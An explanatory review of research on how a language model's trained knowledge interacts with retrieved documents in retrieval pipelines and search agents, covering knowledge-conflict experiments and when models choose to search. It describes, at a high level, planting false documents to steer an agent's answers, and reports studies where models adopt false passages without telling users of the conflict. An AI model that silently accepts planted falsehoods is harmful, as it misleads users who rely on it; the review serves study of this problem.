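# How a language model's own knowledge steers what it retrieves and concludes

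## Where a model's own knowledge enters a search

Training adjusts a large language model's billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the training text well, and this stores a good deal of factual information in the parameters. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany. This knowledge goes out of date because it stops where the training data stop, and a single fact in the parameters is harder to correct than one in an encyclopaedia article.

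In retrieval, a search tool looks through a collection of documents, called the corpus, and passes some of them to the model with the question. The corpus may be a company handbook, an edition of Wikipedia or most of the web. The model often already has a prior belief, which is an answer it gives or leans towards before it sees any retrieved document. Researchers can measure how often such answers are right by testing the model without any search tools. The share of correct replies is the model's closed-book accuracy. A knowledge conflict occurs when a document disagrees with the model's prior belief or with another document.

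A model can be connected to a corpus in two ways. A fixed retrieval pipeline searches once, using the user's question, and gives the model the results. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. The difference matters to anyone who wants to control a model's conclusions by controlling its documents, and it shows up even with a simple question such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

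### The question in a fixed pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built an influential early pipeline of this kind. Their corpus was the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turns the user's question into a list of numbers and fetches the passages whose own numbers match it best, five or ten of them during training. A second component, the generator, is a language model that takes in the question and a passage together and writes the answer. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, one version of the system computes

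p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The factor p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question. Once training has fixed the retriever, this factor depends on the question and the corpus and on nothing else. The generator's factual memory comes in only through p(y | x, z), after the passages have arrived.

Lewis and colleagues tested a corpus swap, changing the search index while keeping the model and questions the same. They collected 82 leadership positions whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, such as the president of Peru (Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, then Martín Vizcarra), and asked about each one using a Wikipedia index from 2016 and another from 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the years didn't match, accuracy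 fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Some of that 12% may come from later articles that still name former office-holders.

A result like this suggests that if answers come from documents, replacing the documents should replace the answers, and a reader who doubts a conclusion should be able to check its source. Lewis and colleagues made both points when they described the index as a memory that people can read and write to.

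Even in their system, the corpus did not determine every answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the model answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Checking a cited page can also show that it supports a claim without showing that the model got the claim from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a page that says the same. The citation is correct, but the model may have already known the answer and then found a page to match, which they call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this kind. The direct way to test whether the page produced the answer is to change the page and see if the answer changes too.

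### The question in a search agent

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells access to two search designs. Its developer documentation describes a non-reasoning search, where the model sends the user's query to the search tool and responds from the top results, and an agentic search, where the model analyses results as it goes and decides whether to keep searching.

Suppose an agent's training data end in 2017, when Kuczynski was president of Peru, and its corpus is the December 2018 Wikipedia. It may simply answer "Kuczynski" without searching. If it does search, it may type "Kuczynski government economic policy" to find a page that supports that answer. The results then lean towards articles about Kuczynski, some of which do not mention that he resigned. The agent opens one or two and finds nothing that contradicts its answer. The fixed pipeline, which searches with the user's words, would probably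 have retrieved the corpus's article about his successor, Vizcarra.

An agent can also do better than the pipeline. It might search for "President of Peru 2018", or open Kuczynski's biography, read about his resignation and look up his successor. The freedom to write queries can help or hurt an agent, depending partly on what the model already believes.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether agents search or merely verify, calls queries like the Kuczynski query "model-originated" because their key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning. A "retrieval-originated" query takes its key information from a document the agent has already retrieved. In every model whose searches the study traced, more than half of the queries were model-originated.

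The same point shows up in the formal descriptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of autonomous research agents, write the step that produces queries as

Q = M(P, s, E; θ)

where P is the agent's plan, s the sub-goal it is working on, E the evidence it has gathered so far and θ the model's parameters. In the pipeline's formula the generator's parameters affect only what happens to a passage after retrieval. Here the language model's parameters help to determine which passages arrive at all. Someone who swaps the corpus changes what E can contain and leaves θ as it was.

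For a changed document to change an agent's answer, then, it normally has to get through four stages.

- **Searching at all.** The agent has to use the search tool instead of answering from memory.
- **Surfacing.** The document has to appear in the results of some query that the agent writes.
- **Opening.** The agent has to open the document, having usually seen only a title and a short extract.
- **Accepting.** The final answer has to follow the document and not the prior belief or some other source.

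Observers can tell these stages apart. OpenAI's current interface lets the model choose whether to search, and it logs searching and opening a page as separate actions. With the older interface, the model always searches before it responds, so the agent cannot fail at the searching stage. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) keeps the question and the documents fixed, changes the agent's starting point, and records queries, surfaced documents, opened documents and final answers separately. Its data also show that the stages overlap a little. The search results in its test worlds included nine-word extracts that often revealed the key fact, so an agent could read part of a document without opening it.

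### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this table are made up. They show how losses at separate stages combine, and no experiment has produced them.

| Stage | Search agent | Fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Searching at all | 0.9 | always happens |
| Surfacing | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Opening | 0.8 | no separate step |
| Accepting | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Changed document changes the answer | about 45% | 81% |

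For the agent, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.4536. For the pipeline, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two systems are equally likely to accept a document once it is in context, and none of the agent's four factors is alarming alone. Multiplied together, though, they mean that the person who edited the corpus fails to change more than half of the agent's answers.

Each probability must be conditional on the stages before it, so 0.8 is the chance that the model opens the document given that it surfaced. Multiplying the probabilities is then valid even if one strong belief lowers all of them. It would be a mistake to measure acceptance on documents that a researcher gives the model and apply that rate to an agent that seldom surfaces such documents, because the agent may surface them mainly when the model was unsure to begin with.

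The table leaves out the agent's ability to search again. If the agent writes three queries and each has an independent 70% chance of surfacing the document, the chance that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that at least one surfaces it is therefore 97.3%, which raises the agent's overall figure to about 63%. More queries would add little, because the other three stages cap the overall figure at 65%.

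Independence is the doubtful part. Three queries that all contain "Kuczynski" are closer to one query in three wordings. Suppose that in 60 runs out of 100 the model's belief happens to lead to queries that always surface the document, and that in the other 40 each query has only a 25% chance. A single query still succeeds 70% of the time on average. Three queries now succeed about 83% of the time, not 97%, and the overall figure is 54%. In the extreme case, where the second and third queries return exactly what the first one did, it stays at 45%. (An agent that notices a failed search and deliberately changes tack could do better than independence would suggest. How often agents do this is something to measure.)

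Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason to doubt independence in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. In their account, early findings influence later queries, the choice of documents and the decision to stop. An agent that first meets a supporting document may issue similar queries, open more supporting documents and finish before it reaches any that contradict the answer it currently favours. The second and third attempts then never take place. They tested how much the order of studies matters on 200 questions from a benchmark of systematic reviews, keeping the pool of studies constant. Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing ones moved the average verdict of the studies agents read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to +1. Part of this shift occurs simply because agents tend to read what is ranked near the top. Still, two agents with the same corpus can read quite different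 samples of it, and each could write a report in which every citation is accurate.

### Four ways to change a corpus

Researchers have altered corpora in several ways to test what a model takes from its documents. These alterations are easy to confuse, but the meaning of an unchanged answer depends on which one was used.

**Contradicting a fact** means editing a document so that it disagrees with what the model believes. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) took a passage about the musician Roger Waters and replaced the name of his band, Pink Floyd, with "The Rolling Stones". They then asked which group he and Dave Gilmour had played in. An ordinary pretrained model answered "Pink Floyd", while a model they had trained to follow relevant passages answered "The Rolling Stones". If a model has seen the edited text and its answer stays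 the same, its memory has overridden the text. With an agent, the answer may stay the same because the search never returned the edited passage.

**Removing the answer.** The researcher deletes every document that supports the correct answer and leaves the rest. The remaining documents need not contradict the model. A correct answer must come from parametric knowledge or a lucky guess, so the edit shows whether the model keeps a true belief when its search finds no support for it. The model may abandon that belief. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% when agents searched an index without the supporting documents.

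**Renaming all entities.** The researcher replaces the names of people, places and organisations throughout the corpus and in the question, but keeps the relations between them. Peru, for example, becomes an invented country with an invented president. This removes the prior belief instead of opposing it, so there is no remembered answer for the model to stick to or put into a query. Xiao and Yu get a similar effect by inventing both the names and the relationships. Renaming does not remove general knowledge, such as that presidents resign and vice-presidents succeed them, and the model may recognise a famous story under new names.

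**Adding false documents** leaves the true ones in place. This is the only one of the four that an outsider can easily carry out on the open web, where anyone can publish a page but few can delete someone else's. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which studies how misleading material affects research agents, accordingly treats the evidence as an open environment of web pages, papers and reports. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses "context-memory conflict" for a conflict between a text and the model's parametric knowledge, and "inter-context conflict" for one between texts. Contradicting a fact creates the first kind, and adding false documents creates the second as well. If the agent keeps its answer, it may have trusted its memory or found the true documents more convincing, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

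### Accuracy and control

Whether an agent fails at retrieval when it resists an edited document depends on what we measure. Accuracy is the share of answers that are true. Control by the corpus is the share of cases in which the answer follows the documents when someone changes them. Rejecting a false document makes an agent more accurate but less controlled by the corpus.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organisation replaces the documents behind 100 questions. In 80 cases the new document corrects something the model has wrong, and in 20 it contains an error about something the model has right. An agent that accepts every document scores 100% on control and 80% on accuracy. A more sceptical agent rejects 15 of the 20 errors but also mistakenly rejects 5 of the 80 updates, so it scores 80% on control and 90% on accuracy. A manager who compared only accuracy would pick the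 sceptical agent, then find that one in five document changes had no effect.

Li and colleagues built the separation into their definitions. They call a model controllable if its answer follows a relevant passage even when the passage contradicts its memory, and robust if it ignores an irrelevant passage and answers from memory. A passage counts as relevant if an answer follows logically from it, even if the passage is false. So when their model names the Rolling Stones, it shows the control they wanted, although the answer is factually wrong.

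Which quantity deserves more weight depends on who edits the corpus. A hospital that withdraws a treatment guideline needs an agent that follows the replacement, even if the old guideline appeared often in the training data. Someone who searches the open web has good reason to want an agent that can reject what a page says. In either case, high accuracy doesn't show that the documents controlled the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, with every search tool removed, found the right answer within four attempts to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. The model could have answered those questions correctly whatever the documents contained.

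## Contradicting the model with a supplied passage

Researchers can isolate the accepting stage by giving the model a passage instead of having it search. They then ask a question and check whether the answer follows the passage or the model's prior belief.

In some experiments, models often repeated what they had learned in training even when the supplied passage gave a different answer. In others, they abandoned the same sort of knowledge almost every time. The experiments differed in how well written the contradicting passage was, what other text accompanied it and what the question asked for, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict.

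### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the method that later studies copied or reacted against. The method changes one named thing in a passage (a person, place, organisation, date or number) and leaves the rest unchanged. One of their examples follows.

1. Record the model's answer before any change. To "Who did US fight in world war 1?" the model answers "Germany".
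2. Take a passage that contains the answer, here "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", and replace Germany with Taiwan wherever it occurs.
3. Ask the same question with the altered passage.
4. Count the reply as the original answer (Germany), the substitute (Taiwan) or something else.

In this example the model still answered "Germany". Over many questions, let p_o be the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. The memorization ratio is then

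M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, and there can be many of them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the 2021 results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes. The ratio is then 17/64, or about 27%, and omits the remaining 36% of replies. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies and found that nearly half were made up. For example, one edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

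Most later studies record the model's first answer closed-book, but Longpre and colleagues recorded it with the original passage supplied and kept the questions that the model got right. The model could have taken "Germany" from the passage without already knowing the answer. In that case, it wouldn't be giving up a belief if it later answered "Taiwan". *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem about low memorization ratios, which may mean that the model never knew the original answer.

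The 2021 data suggest that this matters a good deal. Longpre and colleagues further trained their main model, T5, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Its memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on questions with new answers. Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. The model also resisted some absurd edits, keeping the original answer to these questions at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number.

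### One passage or a hundred

Chen and colleagues tested whether these results hold when a model reads more than one passage. They mostly used Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that reads up to 100 retrieved passages together, and replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the model gave its original answer only 2.4% of the time, for a memorization ratio of 3.6%.

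The model's training seems to matter more than the number of contradicting passages. A version trained on 50 passages per question but tested with only one had a ratio of 0.4%, compared with 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the 50 passages for 86.8% of questions, but in the single passage for only 48.5%, so training on 50 rewards copying from the text much more consistently. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that the worse the retriever was during training, the more the model later relied on memory.

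Real searches often return passages that disagree. About 17 of the 100 passages for a typical question mentioned the answer, and Chen and colleagues replaced it with a different answer in a random half of those. The evidence was then evenly split, but the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They conclude that the model uses parametric knowledge to break ties.

The preference for the original answer may also arise because a passage with a random name dropped into it reads less naturally than an untouched one. The preference shrank when Chen and colleagues used more realistic replacements, such as answers from an out-of-date corpus. The choice of passages also mattered, as editing the top-ranked quarter of those containing the answer changed about 30% of answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

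An unchanged answer doesn't always come from memory. In another test, Chen and colleagues turned statements such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" into denials. When they did this to every sentence containing the answer across the 100 passages, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time. The passages still contained "1995", so careless copying would explain this result as well as a strong prior belief would.

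### Crude edits and fluent passages

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the evidence models resisted was badly made. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital may produce a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The mention of the monument still suggests Washington, and ChatGPT gave the capital as "Washington D.C."

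Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write new passages instead of editing existing ones. They first asked each model a question closed-book and had it explain its answer. They then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT make up a passage supporting it. One such passage states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the official government website. Xie and colleagues dropped cases where a passage didn't clearly support its answer. They also dropped cases where a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, which left beliefs that the models held fairly firmly.

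The eight models tested often kept their own answers when the only evidence was a passage with a crude substitution, and in two families the larger models did so more than the smaller ones. All eight usually switched to the passage's answer when the passage was fluent.

Xie and colleagues then gave the model a mix of passages, some supporting its answer and some contradicting it. The table gives memorization ratios for the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

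| Supporting passages | Contradicting passages | ChatGPT keeps its answer | GPT-4 keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4, which kept its answer half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. It fits ChatGPT less well, since ChatGPT slightly favoured the contradicting passage when given one on each side. Some of the preference may also be for familiar wording, because each model had written its own explanation in the first step, while ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passages for every model.

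The order of the passages also affected some models, though it hardly affected GPT-4. PaLM2, a Google model, kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second.

### Correcting a false belief with a real document

Most of these passages replace something true with something false. A company that connects a model to its documents usually wants them to correct the model's errors. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for questions that a model got wrong without a document, then gave it a genuine document containing the right answer. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and then be given a passage that correctly names cholera.

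Across six sets of questions, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. These rates are far below those in the 2021 experiments, but the models sometimes switched to a different wrong answer. On average, Llama 2's smallest version did so 21% of the time and switched to the right answer 77% of the time. Most of its failures therefore came from something other than keeping its original answer, such as misreading the document.

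Kortukov and colleagues also found that a correction is more likely to fail if the model's wrong answer appears in the document. For example, a biography of Tesla that mentioned malaria for an unrelated reason would be riskier than one that didn't mention it. Entity substitution can't reveal this problem because it removes the model's answer from the passage.

Their design keeps only the questions that the model gets wrong, and some of those answers may be guesses that any document would change. We can therefore learn little from the low rates about how a model treats a document that contradicts something it knows well.

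### Tasks that call for memory

In most of these experiments, the model is supposed to answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the contradiction the same and varied the task. They collected questions that a model answered the same way however they phrased the prompt. Then they gave it a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model answered that a boulder from an asteroid had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

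Contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence, but they lowered accuracy in every model tested when the task was to answer from the passage alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points on implausible passages, so its prior beliefs affected its answers even though it was explicitly told to use only the passage.

The reverse happened when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

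Following the document therefore counts as a success in one task and a failure in another, even if the model handles the conflict the same way in both. The size of GPT-5.2's drop needs careful interpretation, because Sun and colleagues used datasets of questions with two or more acceptable answers and scored the model on whether it kept to its own side. A model may reasonably change its answer to such a question after reading a good passage. It would be more worrying if a passage could change its answer about a settled fact as easily.

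### A scheme to reconcile the results

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the earlier studies disagree because they tested models in three different situations. When a model sees a single contradicting document, the document's quality should matter most. When the prompt also involves the model's own answer, the strength of the model's knowledge should matter most. When the instructions specify which source to use, they should largely determine the outcome.

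The scheme is useful, but some of the figures behind it don't match their sources.

| Study | Figure in *Three Regimes* | Figure in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models kept their trained answer 47% of the time | 47% is the share of substitute answers; 17% were original answers |
| Xie and colleagues | Models followed a single fluent passage 96% of the time | The main text gives no such number; the closest is ChatGPT with two contradicting passages (96.3%) |
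| Chen and colleagues | Memorization below 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages | 2.1% and 3.6% on Natural Questions; 10.6% and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a second question set |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% on memory tasks | The same |

The first error reverses the meaning of the number, but the contrast between crude and fluent passages still holds because Xie and colleagues tested both. The scheme also presents a conflict between Xie and colleagues and "Augenstein et al.", but the reference for the latter leads to Xie and colleagues' own paper, so the supposed disagreement is between two experiments in one study. The scheme attributes Chen and colleagues' low ratios to the volume of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the model trained on 50 passages relied on memory even less when it saw only one.

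Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests with 450 PopQA questions and five models. A model saw one false sentence, for instance that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, and then the question. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. In another version, each model first gave its own answer in the conversation and then met the contradicting sentence. The rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%, and the models held on to famous facts more than obscure ones. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of the most obscure third of questions and 71.0% of the most famous third. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.)

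The paper attributes the drop to the model having already committed to an answer. But the later prompt, unlike the single-sentence prompt, also stated that a new source disagreed. A third version reminded the model of its earlier answer within one message, without that statement, and GPT-5.5 switched 98.2% of the time. Since the wording and the conversation changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

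Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. GPT-5.5 did much better here than GPT-5.2 did in *Task Matters*, but the tests also differed, since one used a false sentence on its own, with questions that mostly have a single right answer, and the other used a full passage, with questions that have several acceptable answers.

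These tests support parts of the scheme, showing that instructions matter and that fame goes with resistance in four of the five models (Gemini's result was weak). They did not compare a crude passage with a fluent one or put a supporting document beside a contradicting one, so two of the main explanations still rest on the older studies. The questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works. The models' closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%, so many of the beliefs tested were wrong to begin with. In Llama 4 Maverick, wrong beliefs were overturned more often than correct ones (83% against 57%), as one might expect from the selection in Kortukov and colleagues' study. The other four models showed no clear difference.

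### Which factors hold across models

*Memory vs. Context?* fills part of the gap by testing passage quality on 31 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It compares a single false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, with a fluent passage that elaborates on it. All 31 models gave the false answer more often with the passage, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

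The passage was longer as well as more coherent, and length alone can have a large effect. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. But the same paragraph lowered the rate in several other models, by as much as 39 percentage points. Length can't easily explain an increase in every model, so the case for coherence looks fairly strong.

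Other factors have less consistent effects. Larger models tend to rely more on memory, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and remembered answers. This is partly because the small models never learned some of the facts. Several could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no remembered answer to give instead of the false one. Models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduced reliance on memory in the Qwen3 family and increased it in Ministral-3 Instruct.

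The phrasing of the question could matter more than all of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or another country). These prompts lacked the formatting that chat assistants normally receive, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a figure from one prompt is weak evidence that a model generally follows documents or answers from memory.

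### Accepting a document without mentioning the conflict

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, address the problem that a model may never have held the belief a passage is meant to contradict. They began with 150 questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that were suitable and that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

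When the prompt included a document that contradicted the right answer, the models usually chose the document's false answer, even though they had shown that they knew the right one. They did the same on Xie and colleagues' questions, but not on FaithEval, a benchmark with more blatantly false claims.

Only about a third of the responses in these multiple-choice tests mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In another test, which used realistic writing tasks, models flagged a conflict nearly 100% of the time for the least plausible documents but about 25% of the time for the most plausible. A user who relies on the model to point out errors would therefore get the fewest warnings about errors that are hardest to spot.

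Responses that mentioned the conflict were also more likely to keep the correct answer. Stronger knowledge of a fact might make a model more likely both to detect the error and to reject it, so telling a model to look for conflicts wouldn't necessarily help it keep the correct answer. Luo and colleagues also saw models, most often Gemini and Qwen, point out the conflict and then adopt the document's answer anyway.

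### From supplied passages to search

These results are mostly encouraging for someone who wants to control a model through its documents. A current model will usually accept a single plausible passage that contradicts its own knowledge, unless the prompt gives it a reason not to. Agents are more worrying because they seldom read just a single passage that someone else has chosen.

The mixed-evidence results are probably closer to an agent's situation. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time when it saw two contradicting passages, and 91.0% of the time when it saw one contradicting passage and two supporting ones. Xie and colleagues chose the mix of passages, but an agent's own queries partly determine the mix it sees. An agent that bases its queries on what it already believes may collect supporting passages that later lead it to reject a contradicting one.

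Acceptance is also just the last of the four stages. In the earlier illustrative calculation, perfect acceptance would raise the share of changed answers only from about 45% to about 50%. These experiments could not measure losses at the other three stages, because the researchers had already found the passage and supplied it to the model.

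## Deciding to search and wording the query

A corpus can't influence an answer unless the agent searches it. If the agent in the earlier illustrative calculation searched 20% of the time instead of 90%, changing a document would change about 10% of the agent's answers instead of 45%.

### Familiar facts and recent news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when five commercial models search, giving each its own company's web search tool. They used a language model to write 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about well-known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi. The researchers believed the models had not seen these articles in training. Every question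 included "not enough information" as an option.

Without search, all five models answered at least 98.5% of the familiar questions correctly, so searching could hardly improve accuracy on them. The table shows how often three of the models searched. A time cue is a word or number in the question, such as "recent", "November" or "2025".

| Model | Familiar facts | Recent news, all | Recent news with a time cue | Recent news without one |
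|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

The table leaves out the other two models because their search records are unreliable. The test software recorded a search every time Gemini 2.5 Flash replied, whether or not it had searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku's record went unchecked, and some of its answers suggested that it never received any search results.

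Mistral Small often declined to answer news questions that its search tool would probably have resolved, so its low search rate does not look like simple overconfidence. Of the 152 news questions on which it skipped the search, it chose "not enough information" on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

Differences in the instructions may explain part of this. Mistral Small's prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts outside its knowledge, while a software error left that instruction out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. But Grok 4 Fast received the instruction and still searched on 90% of the news questions.

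Time cues appeared in 58% of the news questions and in only one familiar question, so a model could separate the two groups fairly well just by looking for dates. The news questions without cues may also have been easier to guess. Without a search tool, the models answered 69% to 79% of news questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four substantive options, so skipping the search may sometimes have been sensible.

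Neither group of questions includes familiar questions whose answers have changed, which matter most after a corpus swap. Pathirage and Srijomkwan deliberately kept time-sensitive information out of the familiar questions. "Who is the President of Peru?" contains no time cue, and a model may have seen an answer to it many times in training. If models treat it like the question about the arms treaty, they will almost never search, and an updated article will have little effect. They may have learned to check because presidents change, but the experiment didn't test this.

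### Searches that the model did not need

Other studies address the concern that models search too much. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines Search-R1, a method that trains a search agent by rewarding it for correct final answers. The tested agent searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them correctly from memory. Its overall accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 27.6% for a model trained from the same starting point to answer without search. Searching therefore improved accuracy on average, and the reward gave the agent no reason to skip searches it didn't need.

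*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in mathematics, where the tool was a Python interpreter. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards only for correct answers, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Further training with a small penalty for each call cut the average in later tests from 5.1 calls to 1.7, with accuracy about one percentage point lower.

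The models Zeng and colleagues tested were also poor at judging when they needed the tool. The commercial models averaged 0.53 calls on problems they usually solved unaided and 0.58 on harder ones. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time without help, yet it often made none on problems it nearly always got wrong. The researchers warn that these findings may not apply to search engines. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, at least, were much better at distinguishing familiar facts from recent news when deciding whether to search.

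Too much searching can make answers worse as well as more expensive. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on the unanswerable ones it lowered the share of replies that correctly declined to answer from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%.

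Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average of the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. (The nine individual figures without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%.) For most of these models, then, search greatly improved results on answerable questions and slightly worsened them on unanswerable ones.

Someone who wants to control an agent through its corpus should be less worried by these extra searches. In this research, a search counts as "unnecessary" if the model would have been right without it. But only a search can show whether the documents still agree with the model's memory, so an agent that searches every time at least has a chance to notice when they don't.

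Training an agent to search less can remove that chance. Lin and colleagues' alternative to Search-R1, also called AdaSearch, works as follows.

1. Train the model to answer questions in two ways, once from memory and once with search, and reward correct answers in both.
2. Have the model answer each training question several times from memory. Label the question "yes" if at least half of the answers are right and "no" otherwise.
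3. Train the model to reason about whether it can answer a question from memory and to predict the label.
4. In use, have the model make this decision first. It answers from memory if it predicts "yes" and searches if it predicts "no".

The table compares this method with Search-R1 and with a simple penalty for each search. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions. The third column gives the share of skipped searches where the model could answer correctly from memory.

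| Base model and method | Accuracy | Skipped searches that were safe to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 38.1% | almost never skips |
| Qwen2.5-3B, penalty per search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Search-R1 | 40.7% | almost never skips |
| Llama-3.2-3B, penalty per search | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was only about two percentage points less accurate. But around half of the searches it skipped were on questions it got wrong from memory. Skipping those searches had little effect on overall accuracy because search would also have failed on many of the same questions. Some of the errors may be only differences in wording, since the scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer.

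Replacing the corpus after training would make the problem worse. The labels in step 2 come from a fixed set of correct answers, so "yes" means that the model's memory matched those answers during training. If the documents then change, the agent will tend to skip searching on exactly the questions where its memory used to be right. Lin and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in their main tests, so their results don't measure this effect.

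### Searching with an imagined document

An agent's beliefs can also affect the words it searches for. For example, the methods Query2doc and HyDE have a model write an imaginary answer before it retrieves anything, then use that answer in the search. This can help because a short question may share few words with the page that answers it, while an imaginary answer, even one with mistakes, may look more like that page.

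Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested both methods. Their version of Query2doc has three steps.

1. The model writes a passage that answers the question.
2. A program joins five copies of the question to the passage, which makes one long query.
3. A keyword search ranks the documents by the words they share with this query.

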